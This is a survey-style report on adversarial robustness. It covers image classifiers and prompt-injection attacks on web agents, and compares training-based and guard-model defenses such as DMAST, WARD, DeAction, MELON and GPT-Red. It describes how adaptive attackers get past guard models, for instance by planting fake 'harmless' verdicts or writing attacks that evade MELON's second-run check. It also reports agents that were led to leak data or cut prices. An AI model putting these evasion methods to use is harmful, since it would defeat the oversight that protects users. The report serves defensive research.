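A network that resists several kinds of attack separately may still fail when an attacker mixes them. Tramèr and Boneh tested attacks that used a fraction of the permitted rotation and the remaining fraction of the permitted pixel change. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 65.7% against the more damaging of the two separate attacks to 56.0% against the mixture, and on MNIST it fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. Mixing two kinds of pixel change lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy much less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

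### A map of attacks on web agents

Attacks on web agents can differ in kind, even though no single number measures how far a deceptive page is from an honest one. An attack may use a planted instruction, a misleading button or a false claim. It may reach the agent through the page's text or the screenshot. The attacker may put everything on one page or spread it over several.

A shop can also alter a product photograph in ways a person wouldn't notice, as in attacks on image classifiers. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (2024) studied an attacker who could either add one piece of text to a listing or change each colour value in one picture by up to 16/256. The picture took up about 5% of the screenshot.

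Two training systems cover screenshots as well as text. DMAST (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Dual-Modality Multi-Stage Adversarial Safety Training*) trains the agent itself. *WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate guard model that checks each page and flags suspicious ones. The table shows what DMAST, WARD, AdvSim2Real and ARLAS cover.

| What misleads the agent | In page text | In the screenshot | Over several steps |
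|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | AdvSim2Real, ARLAS, DMAST, WARD | DMAST, WARD | ARLAS, DMAST |
| Misleading button or form | DMAST, in part | DMAST, in part | None of the four |
| False claim about a product or seller | None of the four | None of the four | None of the four |
| Imperceptible change to a picture | Does not apply | None of the four | None of the four |

The boundaries aren't strict. AdvSim2Real's attacker can write any notice, and some of its notices may mislead without giving an instruction. DMAST's attacker can add working forms and buttons, such as a fake date error with a box for the user's email address and a button marked "Verify Account". But DMAST's attacker always aims to make the agent reveal personal data, so the agent gets no practice with a pre-ticked warranty box.

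DMAST's attacker also acts at every step. After training, it sometimes used one insertion to override the agent's instructions and the next to request the data. WARD's guard receives only the user's task and the current page, so it would probably miss a scam whose pages each look harmless on their own.

### Text, screenshots and other settings

Liu and colleagues first measured how much the attack's channel matters to an agent without adversarial training. Gemma 3 27B attempted 125 small web tasks eight times each while holding made-up personal details. The attacker wrote the same kind of insertion each time, and the researchers showed it to the agent in the page's text, in the screenshot or in both.

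| Where the attack appeared | Tasks completed safely | Data revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 36.9% | Not applicable |
| Text only | 15.9% | 24.1% |
| Screenshot only | 15.6% | 34.4% |
| Both | 15.8% | 35.7% |

The screenshot was the more dangerous channel, and adding the text version made little difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that safety training concentrates on text, which is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

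DMAST trains a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, in three stages. The model first imitates a stronger one. It then learns from examples in which the page contains an attack but the reasoning and action stay on the user's task, without mentioning the attack. Finally, it plays both attacker and agent and learns from the results. Every inserted attack changes both the text and the screenshot.

On 100 tasks from VisualWebArena, a set of more realistic websites not used in training, the rate at which the agent revealed data fell from 41.2% to 21.4%. Task completion rose from 6.2% to 10.2%, which could be due to chance. Training on simple pages therefore gave some protection on unfamiliar ones, but the attacker's goal was the same in both. The results also combine the two channels, so they do not show whether training on text alone would have protected the agent against attacks in screenshots.

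A safety prompt without any training lowered the rate further, to 8.2%, but the agent completed only 3.1% of tasks. DMAST with the same prompt revealed data on 7.2% of tasks and completed 8.2% of them.

An attack's success can depend as much on the setting as on the channel. In *MMA-SafetyBench*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine existing models against forged alerts and instructions in 1,083 recorded tasks. The average attack success rate was 43.0% on web pages, 48.9% in documents, 51.2% on phones, 63.7% on desktop computers and 69.2% in videos. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate of the nine in documents, at 21.0%, but followed the attack in 73.7% of desktop tasks.

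The attacks also differed between settings, so some may just have been better made. On the web, phone and desktop tasks, an attack counted as successful if the model chose to click within the malicious target, even if the click would have done no harm. The results show that a good score in one setting is weak evidence about performance in another. They do not show how far adversarial training transfers, because Cui and colleagues did not train any of the models against these attacks.

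### Where the planted instruction appears

WARD measures transfer more clearly, although for a guard instead of an agent. Cao and colleagues built about 178,000 training examples, roughly half of them harmless. In one part of the data, attacks are added to real web pages, for example as banners, footers or pop-ups. In the other, they appear in user-written content on simulated sites, such as emails, comments and product descriptions. The researchers trained a small guard on each part separately and on both together.

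| Guard's training data | Attacks detected, pop-up test | Attacks detected, VPI-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| User content only | 81.2% | 99.4% |
| Page additions only | 100.0% | 76.5% |
| Both | 99.7% | 98.7% |

VPI-Bench puts instructions in the visible part of shopping, news, email and messaging pages. Each specialist missed about a fifth of the attacks on one of the two tests, and the guard trained on both did almost as well as the better specialist on each. This is more encouraging than the results for image classifiers, where training against several kinds of attack lowered robustness to some of them. The two placements may not conflict because attacks in both can be detected from the same clue, an instruction that doesn't serve the user's task. The combined guard also had more training data, which may partly explain its success.

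Detection dropped much more when the attacker's instruction targeted the guard instead of the agent, for instance with a fake verdict that labels the page harmless. On VPI-Bench pages with such text in both channels, the larger version of WARD detected only 17.3% of attacks before it had trained on this trick, and 100% after it had trained on other examples of it.

WARD also raised few false alarms on ordinary pages, wrongly flagging less than 0.4% of steps in WebArena, a standard set of web tasks. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss imperceptible changes to the page's pixels, since it looks for content with a readable meaning.

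### From planted instructions to scams without them

Training against planted instructions might make an agent or a guard more suspicious of deception in general, or might only teach it to recognise planted instructions. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) partly tested this in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, using pop-ups with ordinary requests, such as signing in again because a session has expired. Nothing visible mentions the attacker's goal, but the button starts a malicious download or leads to a page that collects passwords or permissions.

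These pop-ups ask the agent to do something, unlike the reviews on the fake kettle shop, which only make false claims. They fall between the planted instruction and the misleading button. The test covered six pop-ups and three harmful outcomes on copies of ten websites. Two agents based on Qwen3-VL-8B visited every page three times. One saw only screenshots, while the other also received a list of the page's controls.

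| Defense | Harmful step completed, screenshots only | Harmful step completed, with list of controls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | 89.3% |
| WARD | 91.5% | 87.0% |
| WARD, retrained on these pop-ups | 0.0% | 0.0% |

WARD stopped every attack when Cao and colleagues tested it with agents on VPI-Bench, where the harmful instruction is visible. But it gave almost no protection against a pop-up with an innocent-looking request, because its training on tens of thousands of planted instructions did not transfer to that attack.

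Retraining fixed this, but the guard then raised many more false alarms. Zhang and colleagues also made harmless pop-ups by replacing the instructions with legitimate notices and removing the harmful links. The original guard raised false alarms on 1.1% of them. After retraining, the rate was 38.9% in the screenshot-only setting and 76.7% in the other setting. On harmless pop-ups from VPI-Bench, it rose from 0% to between 42% and 46%.

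The retrained guard seems to have become more likely to flag pop-ups in general. A likely reason is that its input lacked the main sign of harm in these attacks, which was the address a link led to. WARD reduces each page to its text and the names of its HTML tags, which probably removes those addresses. Training on more examples won't teach a guard to check information that is missing from its input.

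An agent trained against planted instructions might do better than a guard. One reason to doubt this is that sticking to the user's request defeats a planted instruction but leads the agent to pay the scammer at a fake shop.

Zhang and colleagues also tested DeAction, a guard that checks whether each action fits the user's task. It reduced the share of harmful steps from 92.0% to 60.9% for the screenshot-only agent and from 89.3% to 70.4% for the second agent, mainly by blocking requests to allow notifications or install a browser extension. Those requests are unrelated to the task, whereas paying for the kettle is what the user asked for. DeAction also raised an alarm in 43 of 60 harmless runs with the second agent.

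Some training against planted instructions could even make scams more dangerous. DMAST rewards the agent for completing the task and teaches it to continue without mentioning the attack, which is the wrong response to a fake shop.

A direct test would give two agents the same amount of practice on ordinary tasks but also train one of them against planted instructions. Both would then visit honest shops and scam sites that contain no planted instructions. The test could start with ScamWorld's sites, leaving out any that contain instructions aimed at agents. If the training transfers, the agent that received it should fall for fewer scams than the other agent and buy from the honest shops just as often.

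## Unforeseen attacks and attackers who adapt to the defense

Maini and colleagues could train one network against three kinds of change because they knew all three in advance. Defenders may not know what methods a real attacker will use. Online advertisers, for example, alter the pixels in their adverts to get past ad blockers trained on earlier adverts, as Kang, Sun and colleagues point out in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019). An adaptive attacker can also keep adjusting the attack until it works.

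### A test made of attacks kept out of training

Kang and colleagues built a test for image classifiers from six attacks, which they ask developers not to use in training:

- changes with a limit on their total
- a slight warping of the picture
- changes to the compressed JPEG version of the picture
- simulated fog
- simulated snow
- a patterned texture laid over the picture

A gradient search adjusts each attack to the picture and the network, for example by changing the direction and brightness of the snowflakes. Random fog and snow hardly affected the classifiers, but snow adjusted by the search caused confident errors even though it was lighter than the random snow.

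Thick enough fog will defeat any classifier, so raw accuracy says little about how good a defense is. Kang and colleagues therefore compare each network with specialists, which are networks that trained against the attack in question. For an attack A, the score is

UAR(A) = 100 × (the network's accuracy under A, summed over six sizes of attack) / (the best specialist accuracy, summed over the same six sizes)

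Suppose the specialists score 85%, 75%, 60%, 45%, 25% and 10% as the fog gets thicker, for a total of 300. A network that scores 70%, 45%, 20%, 10%, 4% and 1% totals 150, so its UAR is 50. The network's overall score for unforeseen attacks is its average UAR over all six attacks.

The six sizes range from attacks that have little effect on a specialist to ones that fool it most of the time or confuse people. A narrower range could mislead. For example, one network trained against Euclidean changes seemed to resist warping too, but only when the warping was slight.

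Kang and colleagues trained 48 networks on 100 of ImageNet's categories. The table shows five networks of the same design. The caps are on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Trained against | Clean accuracy | Score against capped changes | Score on the six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| Capped changes, cap 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| Capped changes, cap 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
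| Capped changes, cap 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| Euclidean changes, limit 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Kang and colleagues conclude that existing defenses give little robustness to unforeseen attacks. That seems too harsh, since adversarial training did carry over to attacks it had never included. The best network reached about half of the specialists' accuracy, compared with about a seventh for the undefended network.

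The three rows for capped changes are more worrying. Raising the cap from 4 to 32 improved the score against capped changes by 16 points but lowered the score on unforeseen attacks by more than 10. A developer who tested only the kind of attack used in training would have picked a network that was worse against the unforeseen attacks. Lower clean accuracy does not fully explain the drop, because a network trained against even larger Euclidean changes had a clean accuracy of only 68.3% and still scored 50.5 on the unforeseen attacks.

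### Preparing for attacks nobody has named

One way to prepare for unforeseen attacks is to train against a set of perturbations wide enough to include most future attacks. In 2020, Laidlaw and colleagues proposed limiting how different the altered picture looks, instead of how much its colour values change. They measured this difference with LPIPS, a distance that compares a neural network's internal responses to two pictures and roughly matches human judgement. During training, the attack generator searches within a set LPIPS distance of the original picture for any alteration that fools the classifier.

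The resulting networks withstood several attacks not used in their training, including capped changes, Euclidean changes, recolouring and small spatial distortions. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, fairly object to calling these attacks unforeseen, because the perceptual attack used in training was stronger than any of them and already included a large part of each. The method is still useful to a defender, but it works by covering more attacks in advance.

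To copy it, a web developer would need a measure of how different two pages seem to a shopper. On the fake kettle shop, for example, changing one bank detail matters more than rewriting every review.

Dai and colleagues use a stricter definition. Let S be the alterations that the trainer prepared for and T the alterations that the attacker can really make. The attacker is unforeseen if T contains everything in S and more besides. Write L_T and L_S for the network's average worst-case loss on new pictures under each set, and L̂_S for the loss under S on the training pictures, which is the only one the trainer can measure. Then

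L_T − L̂_S = (L_T − L_S) + (L_S − L̂_S)

The first bracket is the extra loss from attacks the trainer left out. The second bracket is the gap that appears in robust overfitting, when the model faces a familiar attack on new images.

To limit the first bracket, Dai and colleagues divide the network in two. One part turns a picture x into a list of numbers, its features h(x), and the other part chooses a label from those features. They define the variation of the features over T as

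V(h, T) = the average, over pictures x, of [ max over x₁, x₂ in T(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ]

This measures how far an attacker can push the features apart. Suppose that moving the features by one unit changes the loss by at most K. For any picture, take the most damaging version in T and the most damaging version in S. Both versions lie in T, so the distance between their features can't exceed the maximum in the bracket, and their losses can't differ by more than K times that distance. Averaging over all pictures gives

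L_T − L_S ≤ K × V(h, T)

The trainer doesn't know T and so can't calculate this bound, but can calculate the variation over S and add it to the training loss as a penalty. The penalty helps if features that change little under the known alterations also change little under the unknown ones. Dai and colleagues assume a mathematical link of this kind, which nobody can check for an attack that doesn't exist yet. The penalty also has to stay moderate, because a network could eliminate the variation by giving every picture the same features, which would make it useless.

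In practice, the penalty improved robustness to unforeseen attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a small subset of ImageNet. When Dai and colleagues added it to Laidlaw's method, robust accuracy against perceptual attacks rose by 21%. The combination also achieved the best result at the time against the union of capped, Euclidean, spatial and recolouring attacks.

### Go programs that trained against their attackers

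The board game Go is an intermediate case between image classification and web browsing. A Go program makes many moves against an opponent who reacts to them, as a web agent might, but the rules define exactly what the opponent may do and who has won. A defender therefore doesn't have to deal with unclear labels or lenient judges.

In 2022 researchers trained an adversary that regularly beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human player, by exploiting its poor handling of large groups of stones connected in a ring. In 2024 Tseng and colleagues tested three versions of KataGo meant to fix this weakness. One had trained on hand-made examples of the attack, one had trained against a series of new adversaries in turn, and one had a different network design. Some withstood the known adversaries, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly with new variations of the ring attack.

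So even repeated rounds of adversarial training taught the program to handle only the particular ways its training opponents had used rings, not rings in general. An agent could likewise learn to refuse the £50 gift card in every form its training attacker tried, and still add one when a different attacker asks.

### Twelve published defenses for language models

Nasr and colleagues used four methods to adapt attacks to language-model defenses: gradient search, a language model that learned from rewards, an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrote the most promising attacks, and an online competition with more than 500 people. For each of the 12 defenses, they chose the method that seemed most likely to work and otherwise followed the defense's original test as closely as they could.

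| Kind of defense | Name | Success of the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| Training on examples of attacks | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
| A separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden check | MELON | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defense |

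By contrast, the prompt-based defenses let through as few as 1% of the standard attacks in AgentDojo, which are fixed. Meta SecAlign, a successor to the SecAlign method described earlier, let through 2%.

Attacks on MELON show how knowing the defense helps an attacker. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action both times. An attacker who didn't know about this check still succeeded 76% of the time. An attacker who knew about it could write an attack that took effect only in the first run, to avoid the alarm.

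The defenses that trained on attacks are the most similar to the agents considered here. Nasr and colleagues compare the failure of these defenses to that of image classifiers trained on weak or precomputed attacks. They say training has produced meaningful robustness only when the search for attacks runs inside the training loop, and only against attacks that the search covers. By this reasoning, we can't predict from the 96% attack success rate against Meta SecAlign how an agent like AdvSim2Real's would do.

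However, one of the 12 defenses, a detector called Data Sentinel, was trained with a min-max objective much like the one for images, and it failed in every case that Nasr and colleagues tried. A min-max objective evidently doesn't help much if its inner search misses the attacks that matter.

Two features of the study make the defenses look worse than they might in daily use. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defense could be broken at all, not how much effort that would take. The competition also pooled the efforts of hundreds of people, so its results aren't directly comparable with those of a single automated program. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

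### Training Gemini against generated injections

Google DeepMind (2025) describes a training method to defend Gemini that is closer to those used on web agents. An automated attacker generated injections designed to obtain sensitive information in realistic scenarios, and the developers fine-tuned Gemini to ignore them and carry out the user's original request. They report that this lowered attack success considerably with little effect on normal tasks.

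SecurityWeek gives figures for one adaptive attack, which repeatedly tests injections on the model, discards the failures and develops the rest. In an email scenario, it succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. The two versions differ in more than their adversarial training, so the training may not account for the whole drop. SecurityWeek regards the result as a success because it makes attacks harder and more expensive. That is a reasonable standard for a company, but a defense that fails about half the time does little to stop an attacker who can send more than one email.

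Google doesn't rely on training alone to protect its browser agent in Chrome. It describes the model that plans the agent's actions as inherently vulnerable to prompt injection, because that model has to read untrusted pages. A separate model that has no access to those pages checks each action, and the user must confirm the critical ones.

### Ten rounds of rewriting a pop-up

The pop-ups that defeated WARD in the previous section used default, fixed wording. Zhang and colleagues also let an attacker adapt them. The attacker, a language model, received a description of the defense but not its parameters. It could revise the pop-up's text and the look of the page for up to ten rounds, with feedback from the defense or the agent after each round. The button still had to lead to the same harmful step, and the visible text had to look innocent.

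The adapted attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average, for both kinds of agent. That average is a poor measure of how much adapting the attacks helped, because most of the defenses had already failed against the default pop-ups. The effect is clearer for the defenses that had offered some protection. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent completed the harmful step.

| Defense | Screenshots only, default | Screenshots only, adapted | With list of controls, default | With list of controls, adapted |
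|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard | 24.3% | 78.3% | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| DeAction | 60.9% | 88.3% | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 36.9% | 69.8% | 90.9% | 95.2% |
| WARD | 91.5% | 96.1% | 87.0% | 92.0% |

SnapGuard, which looks for suspicious features in screenshots, seemed by far the best defense, but most pop-ups got past it after a few rounds of redesign. Nearly all of its alarms had come from a check on the page's visual complexity, which plain borders in the screenshots happened to trigger. DeAction held up better for the agent with the list of controls, partly because new wording doesn't change whether an action suits the user's task.

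The attacker doesn't need access to the target agent. When Zhang and colleagues showed the adapted pages to agents built on two other models, the attacks' average success rate across the defenses was between 84% and 95%.

These results also cast doubt on the retrained version of WARD, which stopped every pop-up. The success rates before retraining are those for the default pop-ups, so the drop to 0% appears to have been measured on fixed attacks of a kind the guard had just trained on. Zhang and colleagues do not report testing the retrained guard against an attacker who adapts to it.

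Experiments on web agents have measured how much adaptive attackers weaken defenses added around an agent. The agents in those experiments were small open models without adversarial training. The closest evidence so far for an adversarially trained agent is AdvSim2Real's poor performance against Kimi-K3.

### GPT-Red, an attacker trained at scale

OpenAI has obtained much better results with far more computing power. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained to attack other language models. The model started as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and its training took about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

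GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which an attacker and its defenders train against each other. In each round, a defender works on an ordinary task, such as searching the web, reading email or writing code. GPT-Red receives a goal, such as getting the defender to leak made-up private data, and may edit one piece of outside content that the defender will read. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original content, and it can test drafts on the defender and see its responses before submitting a final version. The defender earns a reward for ignoring the attack and finishing the task, and both models learn from the result.

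An attacker in this position can cheat, for instance by altering something a real attacker couldn't reach. Programs and language models therefore check each attack, and an invalid attack gets no reward. If GPT-Red replaces an image, the new image must preserve the facts the task requires. AdvSim2Real has no such check.

In preliminary experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, the same strategy collapse that DACE's coverage bonus counters in chatbots. Wallace and colleagues gave the attacker many defenders with different strengths, so that no single trick would work on all of them. When they trained an early version of the attacker against nine fixed models and replayed each successful attack on the other eight, the attacks often failed to transfer, which suggests that the attacker had found weaknesses specific to each model. They give no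 figures comparing the variety of attacks from one defender and from many, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

In a smaller experiment on attacks sent as chat messages, defenders improved faster and became more robust when they trained against a learning attacker than when they trained against a frozen one, even if the frozen attacker could test its drafts. Saved copies of the attacker from late in training beat nearly all of the saved defenders more often than early copies did. An attacker that trained against frozen defenders did well mainly against those same defenders.

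GPT-Red is also evidence that automated attackers have caught up with human attackers on at least some tests. Wallace and colleagues used scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition held in late 2025, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human competitors when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than either. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red also persuaded a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and to cancel another customer's order.

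### What GPT-5.6 withstood

OpenAI then included GPT-Red's attacks in the training of GPT-5.6, alongside that model's ordinary tasks. Wallace and colleagues tested the result in several ways.

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 | Source of the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The stronger half of a set of GPT-Red attacks, with the weaker half used in training | Over 50% resisted | GPT-Red |
| Sets of tasks left out of training | Over 50% resisted | GPT-Red |
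| Coding tasks, a whole domain left out of training | Over 50% resisted | GPT-Red |
| New attacks in the competition's scenarios | Under 4% succeeded | GPT-Red, testing drafts on GPT-5.6 |
| The competition's original attacks | All resisted | People |
| Chat messages that imitate the model's own reasoning | 95.9% resisted | A trained OpenAI attacker |

The best result in the first three rows was 89%. Some of the remaining failures may not be real, because the tests contain ambiguous cases and grading errors. On the last test, GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of attacks. It had been trained to give system instructions priority over lower-ranking ones, but its training included no attacks from anything like GPT-Red.

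The coding result is the best evidence in this report that robustness can extend beyond the training data. GPT-5.6 was not trained against injections in coding tasks, where an agent has many more tools and can do more harm, yet it resisted at least half of a set of strong attacks. Kang's networks also kept part of their robustness, so the image results gave no reason to expect complete failure, but agents could easily have done worse.

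The figure of under 4% is impressive because GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise each attack, and the test included none of the outside safeguards that surround the model in a product. The attack success rate had fallen with each OpenAI model since GPT-5.3. By contrast, Nasr and colleagues achieved rates above 90% against most published defenses.

### How new the test attacks were

The jump from 5.2% to 95.9% is the least surprising of these results. OpenAI's attackers discovered during self-play that they could imitate the defender's reasoning, and the test came from one attacker that specialised in doing so. GPT-5.6 was therefore tested on new examples of an attack that its developers knew well. Five of the six sets of chat attacks in that part of the evaluation came from OpenAI's own attackers, and the sixth came from people playing an online game. An attack in a chat message also differs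 from an instruction on a web page, because in chat the user is the attacker.

The three tests in which GPT-5.6 resisted over 50% of attacks change the task or the strength of the attack, but GPT-Red still wrote all the attacks. In the terms used earlier for held-out sets, they resemble "new tasks" with a "familiar attacker". They show that GPT-5.6 did not merely memorise its training scenarios, but they can't show how it would respond to kinds of attack that GPT-Red never generates.

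The competition's original attacks do have different authors, but people wrote them against earlier models, and GPT-5.6 was tested on them unchanged. Meta SecAlign also did well against fixed attacks, stopping 98% of them, but an adapted attack succeeded against it 96% of the time.

In the remaining test, GPT-Red adapted its attacks to GPT-5.6. It could change its wording during the test, but it had learned its skills from models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 had then trained on its attacks. The defender therefore moved second, the reverse of the order in *The Attacker Moves Second*, and GPT-Red had no chance to train against GPT-5.6.

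The Go experiments suggest a better test. OpenAI could freeze GPT-5.6, continue GPT-Red's training with GPT-5.6 as a defender, and measure how quickly attack success rises. It would be even more informative to test GPT-5.6 against an attacker that another company built from a different model, or to hold a competition in which people can try attacks on GPT-5.6 and see the results. Wallace and colleagues report none of these tests. If attack success stayed low in all three, it would be hard to argue that adversarial training protects a language model only against the attacks it has seen.

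The 4% is also an average over attempts, and a real attacker may need only one success. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since some scenarios may be easy to attack and others impossible, so the true figure could be much lower.

### Success rates reported for recent models

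Repeated attempts made attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, much more likely to succeed when the model operated a graphical interface. VentureBeat reports that, without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, the success rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%. If attempts were independent, a 17.8% success rate would imply 98% success within 20 attempts, so attacks evidently kept failing in some scenarios no matter how often the attacker tried. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

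Later models do better. The Decoder reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. On a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Anthropic also lists browser use among the areas where Opus 5's safety improved most.

If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, a score of zero would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. The kettle-buying agent might visit thousands of pages, and its attackers would not pick their methods at random.

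OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, which arrive in chat, and 97.13% of indirect attacks, which arrive in outside content (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in GPT-5.6. Web agents mainly face indirect attacks, so the lower figure is the relevant one.

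These rates cannot be compared across companies, because each company uses its own scenarios, attackers and rules for counting a success. The rates also depend on which techniques the test attacker can use. Anthropic tested an earlier version of its browser extension with an adaptive attacker that tries and combines many techniques already known to be effective. Such an attacker can find new combinations, but the test includes a new kind of attack only after someone has discovered and added it.

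## The cost to ordinary tasks

A low attack success rate is worth less if the model has also become worse at its ordinary work. Adversarial training nearly always makes image classifiers less accurate on unaltered images. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 lost about eight percentage points. Researchers disagree about whether such a loss is unavoidable or a fault of current training methods. A web agent can become less skilled or start refusing legitimate tasks, and the measured losses so far range from none to almost total failure.

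### One reliable clue and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues made the best-known argument that the loss can be unavoidable. Their artificial example, which Tramèr and Boneh later adapted, has one strong clue that is right 95% of the time and thousands of weak clues. Together the weak clues are more reliable than the strong one, but an attacker can reverse them.

Let p be the reliability of the strong clue and 1 − δ the classifier's clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues prove that

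robust accuracy ≤ δ × p / (1 − p)

When p is 0.95, p / (1 − p) is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong clue scores 95% on both. In this example, raising clean accuracy from 95% to 99% lowers robust accuracy by at least 76 points.

The bound comes from the examples in which the strong clue disagrees with the weak ones. Without an attack, these make up about 5% of the data, and the weak clues are right. A classifier that makes errors on only 1% of the data can therefore follow the strong clue in at most a fifth of these examples. Under attack, the clues disagree in 95% of the data, but now the strong clue is right. The classifier still follows it at most a fifth of the time, so it is right on at most 19% of the data.

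More data would not help, because the attacked inputs look just like clean inputs with the opposite label. Tsipras and colleagues also show that, in this setting, ordinary training of a simple linear classifier gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives 95% for both. Adversarial training can therefore lower clean accuracy even when it works as intended.

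### The same calculation for a shop page

Suppose an agent has to decide whether a shop selling kettles is honest. The strong clue is who receives the money. In this example, 95% of scam shops and 5% of honest shops, mostly small traders, ask for a bank transfer to a private individual. The weak clues are a polished layout, trust seals, friendly reviews and a detailed returns policy. Together, these would identify nearly every scam if scammers were careless, but a scammer can copy all of them from a real shop.

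A well-copied scam then looks like an honest shop that takes bank transfers. An agent that buys from 99% of honest shops can turn away at most a fifth of the honest shops that take transfers. It therefore also stops at most a fifth of the scams that ask for transfers, or 19% of all scams. To stop 95% of scams, it would have to turn away every shop that asks for a transfer, including 5% of all honest shops. The bound is the same as before, even though only the dishonest shops disguise themselves.

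These numbers are invented, but the example shows that a more reliable strong clue would help. If that clue were 99% reliable, the bound would allow both clean and robust accuracy to reach 99%. An agent could get closer to this by using evidence that is hard to copy, such as how long the shop's web address has existed. Further training on the same copyable clues would only trade one kind of accuracy for the other.

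### Splitting the error in two

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide a classifier's errors under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of clean pictures that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that a permitted change can push across the boundary between classes. The top network on RobustBench has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy, so its robust error of 26.3% is the sum of 6.3% natural error and 20.0% boundary error.

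Reducing one part can increase the other. In an artificial example from the same paper, the inputs are points on a line divided into strips as wide as the attacker's cap, and the correct answer alternates between "negative" and "positive" from one strip to the next. A classifier that labels every strip correctly makes no natural errors, but an attacker can always move a point into a neighbouring strip, so the classifier's robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, but no attack changes its answer, so its robust error is 50%.

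TRADES, the training method that follows from this split, adds two terms:

loss on the clean picture + β × the largest change in the answer that an attack can cause

The second term ignores the correct label and penalises only answers that change under attack. The developer chooses its weight, β. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tried three values on a subset of ImageNet. Raising β from 1 to 3 lowered clean accuracy from 92.3% to 90.8% and raised robust accuracy from 79.9% to 82.3%. Raising it to 6 lowered clean accuracy by almost two more points and did not raise robust accuracy.

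### Whether real pictures force the choice

Yang and colleagues argue that real pictures are unlike the example with one strong clue. They measured the distance from each picture to the nearest one in a different class. On CIFAR-10, any two training pictures from different classes differ by at least 54 of the 255 brightness steps in some colour value, while the usual attacker may change each value by only 8. On all four datasets they examined, the distance was at least three times the attacker's usual limit, apart from a few duplicates and very noisy pictures.

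If the classes are at least 2r apart and the attacker can move a picture by at most r, a classifier with perfect clean and robust accuracy exists. It compares its input with every possible picture from each class and chooses the class of the nearest one. An attacked panda is still within r of a panda and at least r from every gibbon. The proof does not cover the example from Tsipras and colleagues, where the classes overlap because the strong clue is sometimes wrong and the noise in the weak clues has no upper limit.

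However, building this ideal classifier requires knowing every possible picture of a panda, and a real network has to learn from a sample. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of problems in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and an algorithm can easily learn to classify clean data perfectly. It proves that these conditions don't guarantee that an algorithm can learn the robust classifier from data. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection, noting that even if a perfect classifier exists, current networks may get some of their accuracy from fragile clues that adversarial training takes away.

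Yang and colleagues attribute the loss of clean accuracy to the training methods. Their PGD-trained network correctly classified 99.8% of clean CIFAR-10 training images but only 83.5% of new ones, compared with 93.8% after ordinary training. They then added dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. With TRADES on SVHN, the house-number dataset, dropout raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%.

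Since both scores rose together, at least part of the usual loss in clean accuracy comes from the training method. But dropout did not eliminate that loss. On CIFAR-10, the best robust network with dropout reached 86.4% clean accuracy, more than seven points below a network with ordinary training. The theory shows a better classifier exists, but nobody has yet found a way to train it.

The argument from distance is much weaker for web pages, because a scam page can be almost identical to an honest one. A scammer can copy an honest shop's checkout and change only the account number.

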